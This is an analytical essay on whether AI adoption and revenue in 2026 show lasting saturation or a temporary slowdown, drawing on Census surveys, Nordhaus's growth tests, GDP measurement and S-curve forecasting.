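Spending figures for most sectors are scarce, so researchers often count users instead. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a group of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports from this survey that a quarter of American businesses use AI. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, a group that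 includes software publishers.

AI use is also rising outside technology. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows use in health care and social assistance rising from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent in early October 2026. Use across all businesses rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent, so health care has moved slightly further above the average.

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census Bureau survey data in which AI use was falling among large companies. Two months later the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. The new figures began at a higher level, so joining them to the old series would show a false jump in AI use. They have since risen for firms of every size, though Apollo's chart would have led readers to expect a plateau.

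In the latest figures, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Fixed costs could explain some of the difference, but some would exist without them because larger firms have more employees who might use AI. If each employee had an independent 1 percent chance of using AI, a firm with 20 employees would have an 18 percent chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 250 would have a 92 percent chance.

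Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms were using AI. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of organizations surveyed for 2025 were using it. Much of the difference probably comes from who answers, since the Census figure counts a plumbing business with two employees the same as a bank.

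These percentages don't measure how much work AI does. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and Stanford HAI reports that in almost every business function, fewer than a tenth of organizations had deployed AI agents in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Revenue can therefore multiply without any new adopters if existing users do more with AI, and Anthropic's growth has come mainly from existing customers.

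AI spending as a share of wages measures depth more directly. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. That is about 0.2 percent of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays each year for work people could do remotely.

### Gains outside the technology sector

Firms outside technology will keep raising their spending only if AI earns or saves them money, and so far few of them report large gains. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The flat share could mean that the benefits have stopped spreading. Benefits could also be growing at the companies that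 already had them, which the figure wouldn't show because it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Experiments on single tasks find much larger gains. Stanford HAI cites improvements of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. Light use explains part of the gap. If AI doubles the speed of someone who uses it for 1.5 hours a week, it saves them 1.5 hours, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average over the next three years.

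The economist Torsten Slok sees profit margins as a sign that only technology companies have gained from AI. Margins at the largest technology companies rose from about 15 percent in early 2023 to 25 percent in early 2026, while those in the rest of the S&P 500 stayed near 10 percent, according to his figures in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Productivity Gains Have Yet to Spread Beyond the Technology Sector*.

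Profit margins are better evidence of who makes money from the AI boom than of who has become more productive. Several large technology companies sell the chips and cloud services that everyone else buys, so their margins can rise even if AI doesn't help their own staff. A grocery chain that used AI to cut its costs might have to pass the savings on to shoppers because its rivals had done the same, which would leave its margin flat. Output per hour, adjusted for prices and compared across industries, would be a better measure of productivity gains.

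### Concentration among AI companies

In reports on AI, "concentration" often refers to the number of companies selling it, which is separate from the number of sectors buying it. One company could sell AI to every industry, or a hundred companies could sell only coding tools to programmers.

Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. These figures call for some caution because Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. These shares imply a Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, of about 0.28 among sellers. The index was at least 0.27 in 2023, when OpenAI had 50 percent and Anthropic 12 percent, so concentration may have barely changed even though the leader did. These figures don't show whether hospitals or law firms were buying more AI.

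AI could reach more sectors while fewer companies sell it to each one. If suppliers have to serve a whole industry to recover the cost of adapting AI to it, each industry may have room for only one or two of them. Brookings expects natural monopolies for this reason.

Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share of the AI programming market at 54 percent. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that if business spending on coding levelled off, the company's revenue base would narrow before it diversified. That could hurt Anthropic badly even if AI as a whole had not reached a ceiling, since other companies might be selling to sectors that were still growing.

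### What happens if programming levels off

If the AI market saturates, AI revenue from programming should flatten, and revenue from other kinds of work should grow too slowly to make up for the lost growth. Concentration might then fall, as in case A above, or stay the same if every sector stalled together. Either way, AI spending in health care, law and finance would stay a small fraction of those sectors' wages. If the market kept expanding, that fraction would rise in one sector after another, roughly as it did in programming.

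Researchers need to sort AI revenue by the work customers do, not by product, because people now use coding products for other work. Codex began as a programming tool but is now growing fastest among people who aren't programmers. People also write blog posts in Claude Code, usually with a single instruction, whereas a post written in chat or Cowork typically takes 13 rounds of conversation. If lawyers and marketers move to coding agents, revenue from those agents will keep rising after programmers have stopped spending more. Counting all of that revenue as programming would make AI use look confined to one field while it was spreading to others.

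Health care is the best-documented sector that might follow programming in adopting AI. Tully and colleagues estimate that spending on AI built for health care rose from $450 million in 2024 to $1.5 billion in 2025. AI scribes, which write up a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient, were the largest product at $600 million. Clinicians spend about one hour on documentation for every five hours of care, so halving that hour frees only about 8 percent of their time. The scribe market could therefore become saturated fairly soon.

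Scribe spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while spending on all other health care AI rose about 4.5-fold, from roughly $200 million to $900 million. Spending was already spreading beyond scribes, the sector's first successful use. Health care AI spending would have to reach about $11 billion in 2026 to match programming's sevenfold rise of the year before. Another threefold rise would take it to about $5 billion, which would still be fast growth but not enough to make up for a stall in programming.

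## Output, income shares and other economy-wide indicators

If AI spreads from programming to health care, law and the rest of the economy, the effects should eventually appear in national statistics. The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set out which statistics to watch. He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make the whole economy grow ever faster, and he put the threshold at growth of 20 percent a year. He tentatively concluded that it is not near.

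### Nordhaus's six tests

The tests come from a standard way of accounting for growth:

output growth = capital share × growth of capital + labour share × growth of labour

Capital here means effective capital, so a computer that does twice as much work as another counts as two. If effective capital grows by 10 percent a year, the number of workers stays the same and the capital share is 40 percent, output grows by 4 percent a year. With a capital share of 80 percent, output would grow by 8 percent, and the extra output would pay for more capital, so growth would keep rising.

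Whether the capital share rises depends on σ, this time between capital and labour. In a competitive economy,

capital share / labour share = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

How adding capital changes its share of income depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The share falls if σ is 0.5 and stays the same if σ is 1. If σ is 2, the share rises from 40 to 80 percent once each worker has 36 times as much effective capital, but if σ is 1.25, the same rise requires nearly 8,000 times as much.

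| Test | Why it would happen if capital replaced labour | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Firms can use machines in place of scarce workers | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Output no longer depends on the number of workers | Negative |
| The capital share rises | Machines do more of the work, so their owners get more of the income | Positive |
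| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | Computing gets cheap, so firms accumulate it quickly | Negative |
| Computers and software become a larger part of all capital | Firms invest in the machines that improve fastest | Positive |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded | Statisticians miss improvements in computing | Negative |

The two positive results were weak. The capital share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would take 80 years to rise from 40 percent to 80 percent, which is around the level at which growth passes 20 percent a year in Nordhaus's simulation. He found that computers and software would take even longer to dominate the capital stock.

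These projections are straight lines, so they assume there will be no acceleration, which is what the tests are meant to detect. A commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that the tests rely on fairly little short-term data. However, Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 does not change Nordhaus's conclusions, and they think other causes easily explain the modest rise in the capital share.

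### The Takeoff Tracker

*Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page by Trammell and others, also called the Takeoff Tracker, applies a revised set of tests to American data and is updated monthly. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share, and computers and software as a share of all capital.

They drop σ because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. They drop unrecorded productivity growth because nobody publishes regular estimates of it, though they plan to add a measure based on the lab's own work on the value of free goods. They drop the ratio of capital to output because they think it could rise or fall as automation advances. Suppose a factory worth $3 million produces $1 million of output a year. If its owner spends another $1 million on AI equipment that isn't yet much use, the ratio rises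 from 3 to 4. If the equipment later lets the factory run all night without staff and produce $2 million a year, the ratio falls to 2.

The lab splits the computers-and-software test into three measures and adds seven new indicators, which makes twelve. These were the marks in June 2026:

| Indicator | Mark | The lab's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
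| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | High, but within its historical range |
| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
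| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

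The lab's overall verdict was that there is no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

Interest rates are the most forward-looking of these indicators. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. In a common simplification, the real interest rate equals a rate of impatience plus the expected growth of consumption. If impatience is 1 percent, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the interest rate from 3 to 11 percent. Rates could therefore jump years before output does. But people who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can also push rates up, even if the data centres turn out not to be useful.

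### How an old trend earns a "strong" mark

To assign the marks, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a straight-line trend to each series, usually from 1997 to 2019, and models how long departures from the trend tend to last. It converts shares with the formula ln(share/(1 − share)) so that simulated shares stay between 0 and 100 percent. It then simulates many futures in which the trend stopped in 2010 and only the usual ups and downs continued. To allow for errors in the estimated trend, it refits the model to a made-up history before each simulation.

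The lab compares a one-year average of the actual figures with this simulated range. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral. An average from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence.

The choice of 2010 matters a great deal. Suppose a share was 40 percent in 2010 and kept rising by 0.2 points a year, as it had before, to reach 43.2 percent in 2026. If ordinary fluctuations would take it above 42 percent only one time in twenty, the lab marks it as strong evidence, although the trend hasn't changed. If the lab had extended the old trend to 2026, 43.2 percent would be exactly in the middle of the expected range.

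The lab does this deliberately, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence in itself. That is reasonable for measuring how far the economy has moved towards relying on capital, but it is a poor guide to the effects of recent AI. Both "strong" marks went to trends that began long before ChatGPT. The mild marks for information equipment and electricity are more interesting, because those series turned upward around when companies began building AI data centres.

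With twelve indicators, some would also score well by chance. If every series had only fluctuated around its 2010 level, each would have a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong mark, and two or three would probably get one. In June, five indicators did. Five or more would get one about 7 percent of the time if the indicators were independent, and more often in practice, because several of them measure nearly the same thing.

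### Reading the capital share

The capital share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income, which includes rent, mineral royalties and the earnings of people who run their own businesses. Some economists attribute much of the rise since 2000 to housing or measurement error.

Depreciation can distort the measured capital share especially badly with AI, because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. Suppose a company has value added of $100, pays $60 in wages, sets aside $10 to replace worn-out equipment and keeps $30 in profit. Its capital share is 40 percent. If it switches to equipment that costs another $10 a year to replace, and raises its prices to cover this, value added becomes $110 and the capital share rises to 45 percent. But the owners still keep $30 in profit, and after subtracting depreciation,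 capital gets a third of the income in both cases.

A steady or falling capital share is also weak evidence that people still do most of the work. If people still perform a few weak-link tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, workers could receive nearly all the income even after AI dominates the economy. The lab expects the capital share to approach 100 percent in a takeoff because it assumes machines can replace people everywhere.

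### Capital's share along a supply chain

A company can look highly automated because it buys its parts from suppliers that employ a lot of people. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this. It is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital, added up across the company and every supplier in the chain.

Suppose a chip maker sells chips for $60 to a server maker, which turns them into a server and sells it for $100. For simplicity, assume the chip maker buys nothing from other firms.

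| | Chip maker | Server maker | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $15 | $30 | $45 |
| Income to capital | $45 | $10 | $55 |
| Value added | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Capital share | 75% | 25% | 55% |

The server maker's own capital share is 25 percent, but its network-adjusted share is 55 percent, meaning that 55 cents of each dollar a customer spends on a server go to capital at some stage of production. If the server maker replaced all its workers with robots and the price stayed the same, its own share would rise to 100 percent. The network-adjusted share would rise only to 85 percent, because 15 cents of each dollar would still go to the chip maker's workers. The network-adjusted share reaches 100 percent only when nobody earns a wage at any stage. At that point machines could build more machines without human help, which is the feedback loop behind most forecasts of explosive growth.

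The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the share for the electronics industry, where such a loop might start, and for whichever industry has the highest share. Neither figure has risen. Trammell and Korinek likewise find little sign of such a loop in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. *AI industrial takeoff*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast physical capital could reproduce itself once it no longer needed workers.

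The network-adjusted share can mislead in the same way as the ordinary capital share. Suppose the chip maker automates its last jobs and competition then cuts the price of its chips from $60 to $10, all of which goes to capital. The server now sells for $50, of which $20 goes to capital. The network-adjusted share falls from 55 to 40 percent even though chip making, one of the two stages, is now fully automated. The share can also rise without any automation if a shortage lets chip makers charge more.

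### AI investment and GDP

AI shows up most clearly in national statistics as spending on data centres. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI-related investment in buildings, computers and networking equipment was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022. A summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page lists AI spending as 1.4 percent, but this is close to the total for all computing.

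No official statistic separates AI computers from others, so Juniewicz extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes all spending above that trend to AI. If companies have cut back on ordinary office computers to pay for AI, this method underestimates AI spending.

Investment measures what companies spend in the hope of future output. A data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. Investment adds to GDP growth only when it increases. If companies in a $30 trillion economy raise AI investment from $300 billion to $600 billion, and buy everything domestically, growth that year is one percentage point higher. If they spend $600 billion again the next year, AI investment adds nothing to growth. If construction levels off, GDP growth could therefore slow just as the finished data centres come into use.

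Much AI equipment is imported, and GDP excludes imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by three Federal Reserve economists that AI spending, including software and power supply, contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter. The contribution would have been larger without the imports.

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that this subtraction is too large. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays factories in Asia to make them and sells them to foreign companies that build servers. In the article's example, manufacturing a chip costs $10,000, Nvidia sells it for $40,000, and an American data centre buys the finished server for $50,000.

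| | What GDP should include | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's design work) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so statisticians subtract it from American GDP. They never record it as an export, because the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, confirmed to Epoch AI that it doesn't collect the information needed to do so. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave the $30,000 out of their own figures, so it is missing from measured world output too.

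Epoch AI calculates that measured US growth has recently been about 0.3 percentage points too low, using Nvidia's American operating profit as a stand-in for the value missing from GDP. Measured growth in the latest quarter was only 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the understatement could reach almost two points a year by the end of 2028. If they level off, growth figures will be roughly right again, but measured GDP will still be too low.

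Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP by adding up everyone's income, and it does include Nvidia's profits. It has other faults, such as missing income that people hide from the tax authorities. If GDP leaves out Nvidia's profits, gross domestic income should be higher than GDP, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9 percent lower.

### How much AI itself produces

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure AI's output directly. They imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and human labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports.

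| US "AI GDP" in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing used to develop models | 110 |
| Sales of AI services | 164 |
| Electricity | −12 |
| Labour | −11 |
| Total | about 250 |

That is about 0.8 percent of a $30 trillion economy, close to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It happens to match Juniewicz's figure for investment, but the two measure different things, because the island's output excludes the construction of data centres.

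The total is much less solid than it looks in the table. Korinek and McKelvey use the electricity consumption of American AI chips to estimate how much computing they do, value that computing at rental prices, and assume that half goes to developing models and half to running them. They also assume that companies sell the computing used to run models for one and a half times its cost. Their $164 billion is therefore an estimate of what AI services would sell for, and it counts free chatbots as if somebody paid for them. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a revenue run rate of only $30 billion at the end of that year.

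AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold in dollar terms in 2025, but Korinek and McKelvey find that it grew more than 27-fold after adjusting for quality. They start from the price per token of the cheapest model at a given level of test performance, which fell about 35-fold a year. Models also used 2.2 times as many tokens per answer, so the price of an answer fell about 16-fold. Spending 2.4 times as much at one-sixteenth of the price buys about 39 times as much. Slower progress on the development side lowers the overall figure. A separate estimate on Epoch AI's page, that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, is close to their 16-fold figure.

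At 2023 prices, the AI output of 2025 comes to $31 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. People would not have bought nearly that much at those prices. They use so much AI because it has become cheap, and much of that use is worth little. AI's share of the economy is therefore meaningful only at current prices, and on that basis it was below one percent.

The quality-adjusted figure is still informative about saturation because it can keep rising rapidly while revenue is flat, much as computing kept improving while its share of the economy shrank. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to break this pattern if it can replace workers generally. Customers would then compare the price of AI with a human wage instead of with the price of last year's model, so the price might stop falling and revenue could start to rise as fast as output.

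They also admit that better test scores may not be worth much to customers. If all the gains did pass through to the rest of the economy, US GDP would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 in 2025 than the official figures show. They give this as an upper limit and don't claim that mismeasurement of AI is yet large enough to change the headline numbers much.

### Whether GDP would give any warning

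The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against relying on GDP in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was mainly concerned with the point at which people can no longer change how AI turns out, and he thought this could come before economic growth noticeably accelerated. For example, an AI system might be superb at research or persuasion before firms across the economy used it.

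That worry is about losing control of AI rather than economic dominance, but part of the argument applies to both. National accounts value a company's in-house research at cost. If an AI laboratory got a thousand times as much research out of the same computers and staff, GDP wouldn't change until the results went on sale. Trammell and Korinek likewise argue that the theory of AI automating its own development predicts very little warning in economic statistics, so ordinary figures today can't refute it.

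Ordinary growth figures can neither refute nor support a theory that predicts ordinary growth right up to the last moment. Evidence for such a theory has to come from other sources, such as direct measurements of how fast AI research is speeding up. A slower transition would also be hard to detect in advance. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, output follows almost the same path for about 75 years whether or not people continue to do some tasks forever.

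The best argument for watching GDP is that it is hard to manipulate. Adding 10 percent to US output requires producing about $3 trillion of goods and services that people buy, whereas a company can train its models on questions like those in a benchmark, and investors can bid up its share price. GDP also weights each improvement by what people pay for it. The cost of computing, for example, has fallen enormously since the 1940s, and anyone judging by that alone would have expected several economic revolutions.

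The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted much faster economic growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checks his predictions and finds that US growth passed 3.5 percent in only two of the years it covers. These were 2004, when the housing bubble was starting, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic, so a single year of fast growth is weak evidence of a lasting change. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil conceded that the missing rise in productivity was a sticking point.

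Fast growth would be much stronger evidence about whether AI will transform the economy than ordinary growth is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will transform the economy within five years. Suppose also that growth today would have a 90 percent chance of looking ordinary if the transformation is coming, and a 99 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing ordinary growth should lower their estimate only to 48 percent, while clearly abnormal growth should raise it to 91 percent.

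### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Even people who expect explosive growth disagree about how far in advance economic data would show it. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes this testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

To double in four years, output must grow 19 percent a year. At the 3.1 percent that the IMF forecasts for 2026, doubling takes about 23 years. Both invented paths below start at 3 percent growth, the same rate as in earlier years.

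| Year | Growth if the rate doubles every year | Growth if the rate quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 48% |
| 4 | 24% | 192% |
| 5 | 48% | |
| 6 | 96% | |
| 7 | 192% | |

On the first path, output more than doubles between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5, and it first doubles within a single calendar year in year 7. Christiano would call this slow, although the economy goes from normal to unrecognizable in six years. On the second path, output grows by only 76 percent in the four years before year 4, when it nearly triples. The first path gives several years of increasingly obvious warning, while the second gives about two. In year 1, nobody could distinguish the two paths from each other or from an economy in which AI was about to level off.

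World output has never doubled in four years, which would take growth of about 19 percent a year. If it did, few people would still argue that AI was levelling off as an ordinary industry. The absence of such a doubling would be much weaker evidence that AI had levelled off, because machines could take over most of the work while bottlenecks kept the world economy from ever growing that fast.

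## How to tell lasting saturation from a temporary slowdown

The slowdown in AI revenue in autumn 2026 could be a lull of a few months or the first sign of a ceiling. Growth figures alone can't show which, because an S-curve gives almost no sign of its ceiling until it is close to reaching it.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

On a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve,

growth rate = k(1 − x/L)

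Here x is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Suppose AI revenue is 0.1 percent of world output. Growth is already 1 percent below k if the ceiling is 10 percent of world output, and 0.1 percent below k if the ceiling is 100 percent. A market that would otherwise triple every year would grow 2.97-fold with the first ceiling and 3.00-fold with the second. Once AI revenue reaches 3 percent of world output, growth is 30 percent below k with the first ceiling and 3 percent below with the second, a pace of 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year.

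The next table starts from the market's actual share in August 2026 and uses the same k.

| August of | Share of world output, ceiling of 10% | Share of world output, ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2027 | 0.47% | 0.48% |
| 2028 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 2029 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2030 | 5.7% | 11.5% |

Until 2028 the gap is much smaller than the disagreements over the market's size. Growth also varies a lot for other reasons. Since 2024, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown between 3.1-fold and 7.5-fold a year, so nobody could detect a change of 1 percent.

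*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data generally pin down the growth rate but carry very little information about the ceiling. In the paper's most extreme example, growth is perfectly exponential until the halfway point, so even unlimited, error-free measurements from the first half couldn't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Early data can also mislead when early customers differ from later ones. Programmers took up AI first, and their spending is a poor guide to how much hospitals will buy.

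Forecasts from S-curves also tend to put the turning point close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point moved later as the forecast date did, until the real one arrived. For decades, forecasters have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and the true number was at least ten times as high. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

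A logistic curve through the combined revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of March, July and October 2026 has a ceiling of about $152 billion, only 16 percent above the October figure of $131 billion. The ceiling rises to $276 billion if OpenAI's October figure uses Anthropic's accounting method, so the curve doesn't reliably show where AI revenue will level off.

### One S-curve after another

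A single curve is even more misleading when growth comes from several S-curves in succession. Suppose one AI market levels off at $100 billion and another, ten times larger, follows three years later. The figures in this table are invented.

| Year | First market | Second market | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $0.2 billion | $10 billion | |
| 2 | $50 billion | $1 billion | $51 billion | 5.0-fold |
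| 3 | $90 billion | $12 billion | $102 billion | 2.0-fold |
| 4 | $99 billion | $100 billion | $199 billion | 1.9-fold |
| 5 | $100 billion | $500 billion | $600 billion | 3.0-fold |

A logistic curve fitted to total sales for years 1 to 3 levels off at about $120 billion, but the two markets together will eventually reach $1,100 billion. In year 3 the second market is too small to notice in the total, so a forecaster could find it only by looking at sales in each market separately.

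*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a single logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons for models released up to November 2025. The fit put the curve's inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the fit implied that time horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest update, they have since doubled nearly five times.

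Ge and colleagues meant the curve to show that the data available then fitted a plateau about as well as exponential growth, not to forecast a plateau. They were right that the data couldn't rule out either. They also proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last one flattens. On this account, the trend in capability lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new methods. They estimated that reasoning would reach its turning point in June 2026. METR's November results show no clear slowdown since then, but that is only five months.

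### Other causes of a slowdown

The shape of the curve can't show whether growth has a ceiling, so forecasters have to look at what else changes when growth slows. The first two rows below describe lasting saturation, first of capability and then of the market. The other five describe things that can slow revenue or investment even if there is no ceiling.

| Explanation | Capability | Price | Use | Revenue | Sector spread | Investment |
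|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Stalls, even in unreleased models | Falls as rivals catch up | Rises for some years | Slows late | Continues, then stops | Falls after revenue slows |
| Demand ceiling | Rises | Flat or falling | Flat, even after price cuts | Flat or falling | Stops | Falls after revenue slows |
| Compute shortage | Rises | Rises | Customers queue | Slows | Slows | Rises |
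| Price cuts | Rises | Falls | Rises | Flat or falling | Continues | Steady |
| Slow diffusion | Rises faster than use | Steady | Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Continues slowly | Steady |
| Financing bust | Slows later | Chip rents fall | Rises at first | Rises at first | Continues at first | Falls first |
| Withheld models | Rises inside companies, stalls in public products | Steady | Slows | Slows | Slows | Steady |

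**Compute shortage.** Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent in the third quarter, mainly because it bought short-term computing at high prices, Nolan reports. The company is building its own infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, to replace that computing. If the new capacity opens and chip rents fall but growth still doesn't recover, a shortage wasn't holding growth back.

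Price cuts explain only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Without $600 million of price cuts and discounts, and with the same usage, third-quarter growth would have been about 52 percent. Price cuts could explain more of the slowdown at companies that cut prices further.

**Slow diffusion.** The number of customers who pay Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Ehsan. Anthropic's revenue grew about as fast. Many of these customers probably started small and expanded, since the company's revenue retention is high. To find out how much growth is left in existing capabilities, researchers could track the use of models that have been on sale for a year. If firms are still finding new work for those models, diffusion isn't finished.

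**Financing bust.** Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that AI companies have signed long contracts for computing, while their customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors stopped funding companies with commitments like these, spending on data centres would fall while customers were still using more AI every month. If demand had reached a ceiling, customers would slow down before investors did.

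### Models that companies hold back

Public products are a poor measure of capability when companies don't release their best models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. During the pause, tests of public models could show no progress at Anthropic even if its internal models were improving faster than ever. Its revenue growth could also slow, because the new models wouldn't be on general sale.

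Anthropic also delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Unlike the release pause, this delay also slows capability gains inside the company, so even an evaluator with full access might mistake it for a plateau.

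The delay and a ceiling would look different after a few months. If every later model arrived six weeks late but time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, Anthropic's time horizon on any given date would be about 23 percent shorter than without the delay, and the gap would stay at 23 percent. Near a ceiling, the gap would grow with every model.

Government policy could cause longer delays. Amodei proposes laws that would limit how fast companies can let AI improve itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. If governments agreed, capability could level off for years, but because the plateau would be deliberate, it wouldn't show where the technical limit was. Revenue would probably keep growing for a while as existing models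 spread.

Outsiders can partly get around this problem if evaluators work inside the companies. METR measured Anthropic's unreleased models this way, and Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. When a company is holding models back, a forecaster should give these measurements more weight than public benchmark scores.

### What the autumn readings leave open

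Three of the explanations fit the autumn slowdown badly. Capability was still rising on well-specified tasks, both in public models and in the unreleased models METR examined, so a general capability ceiling is unlikely. Investment and chip supply were still growing, and a financing bust would have reversed that growth. Anthropic announced its release pause in late November, too late to have caused a slowdown that began in the summer.

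A compute shortage is a better explanation, since chip rental prices had risen and Anthropic was paying extra for computing. But a shortage should also raise prices for customers, and the average price American businesses paid per token fell between March and September. More efficient use of chips could explain the drop, or customers could have switched to cheaper models. Switching would point to a ceiling on demand for better models only if customers did it because they no longer needed the best ones, not because the best ones cost too much.

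Anthropic's run rate kept rising in October, while OpenAI's stalled. If customers had as much AI as they wanted, both should have stalled, so OpenAI's stall is more likely to reflect a disappointing model or stronger competition. Demand from programmers could still be levelling off if Anthropic was growing mainly by selling to other people.

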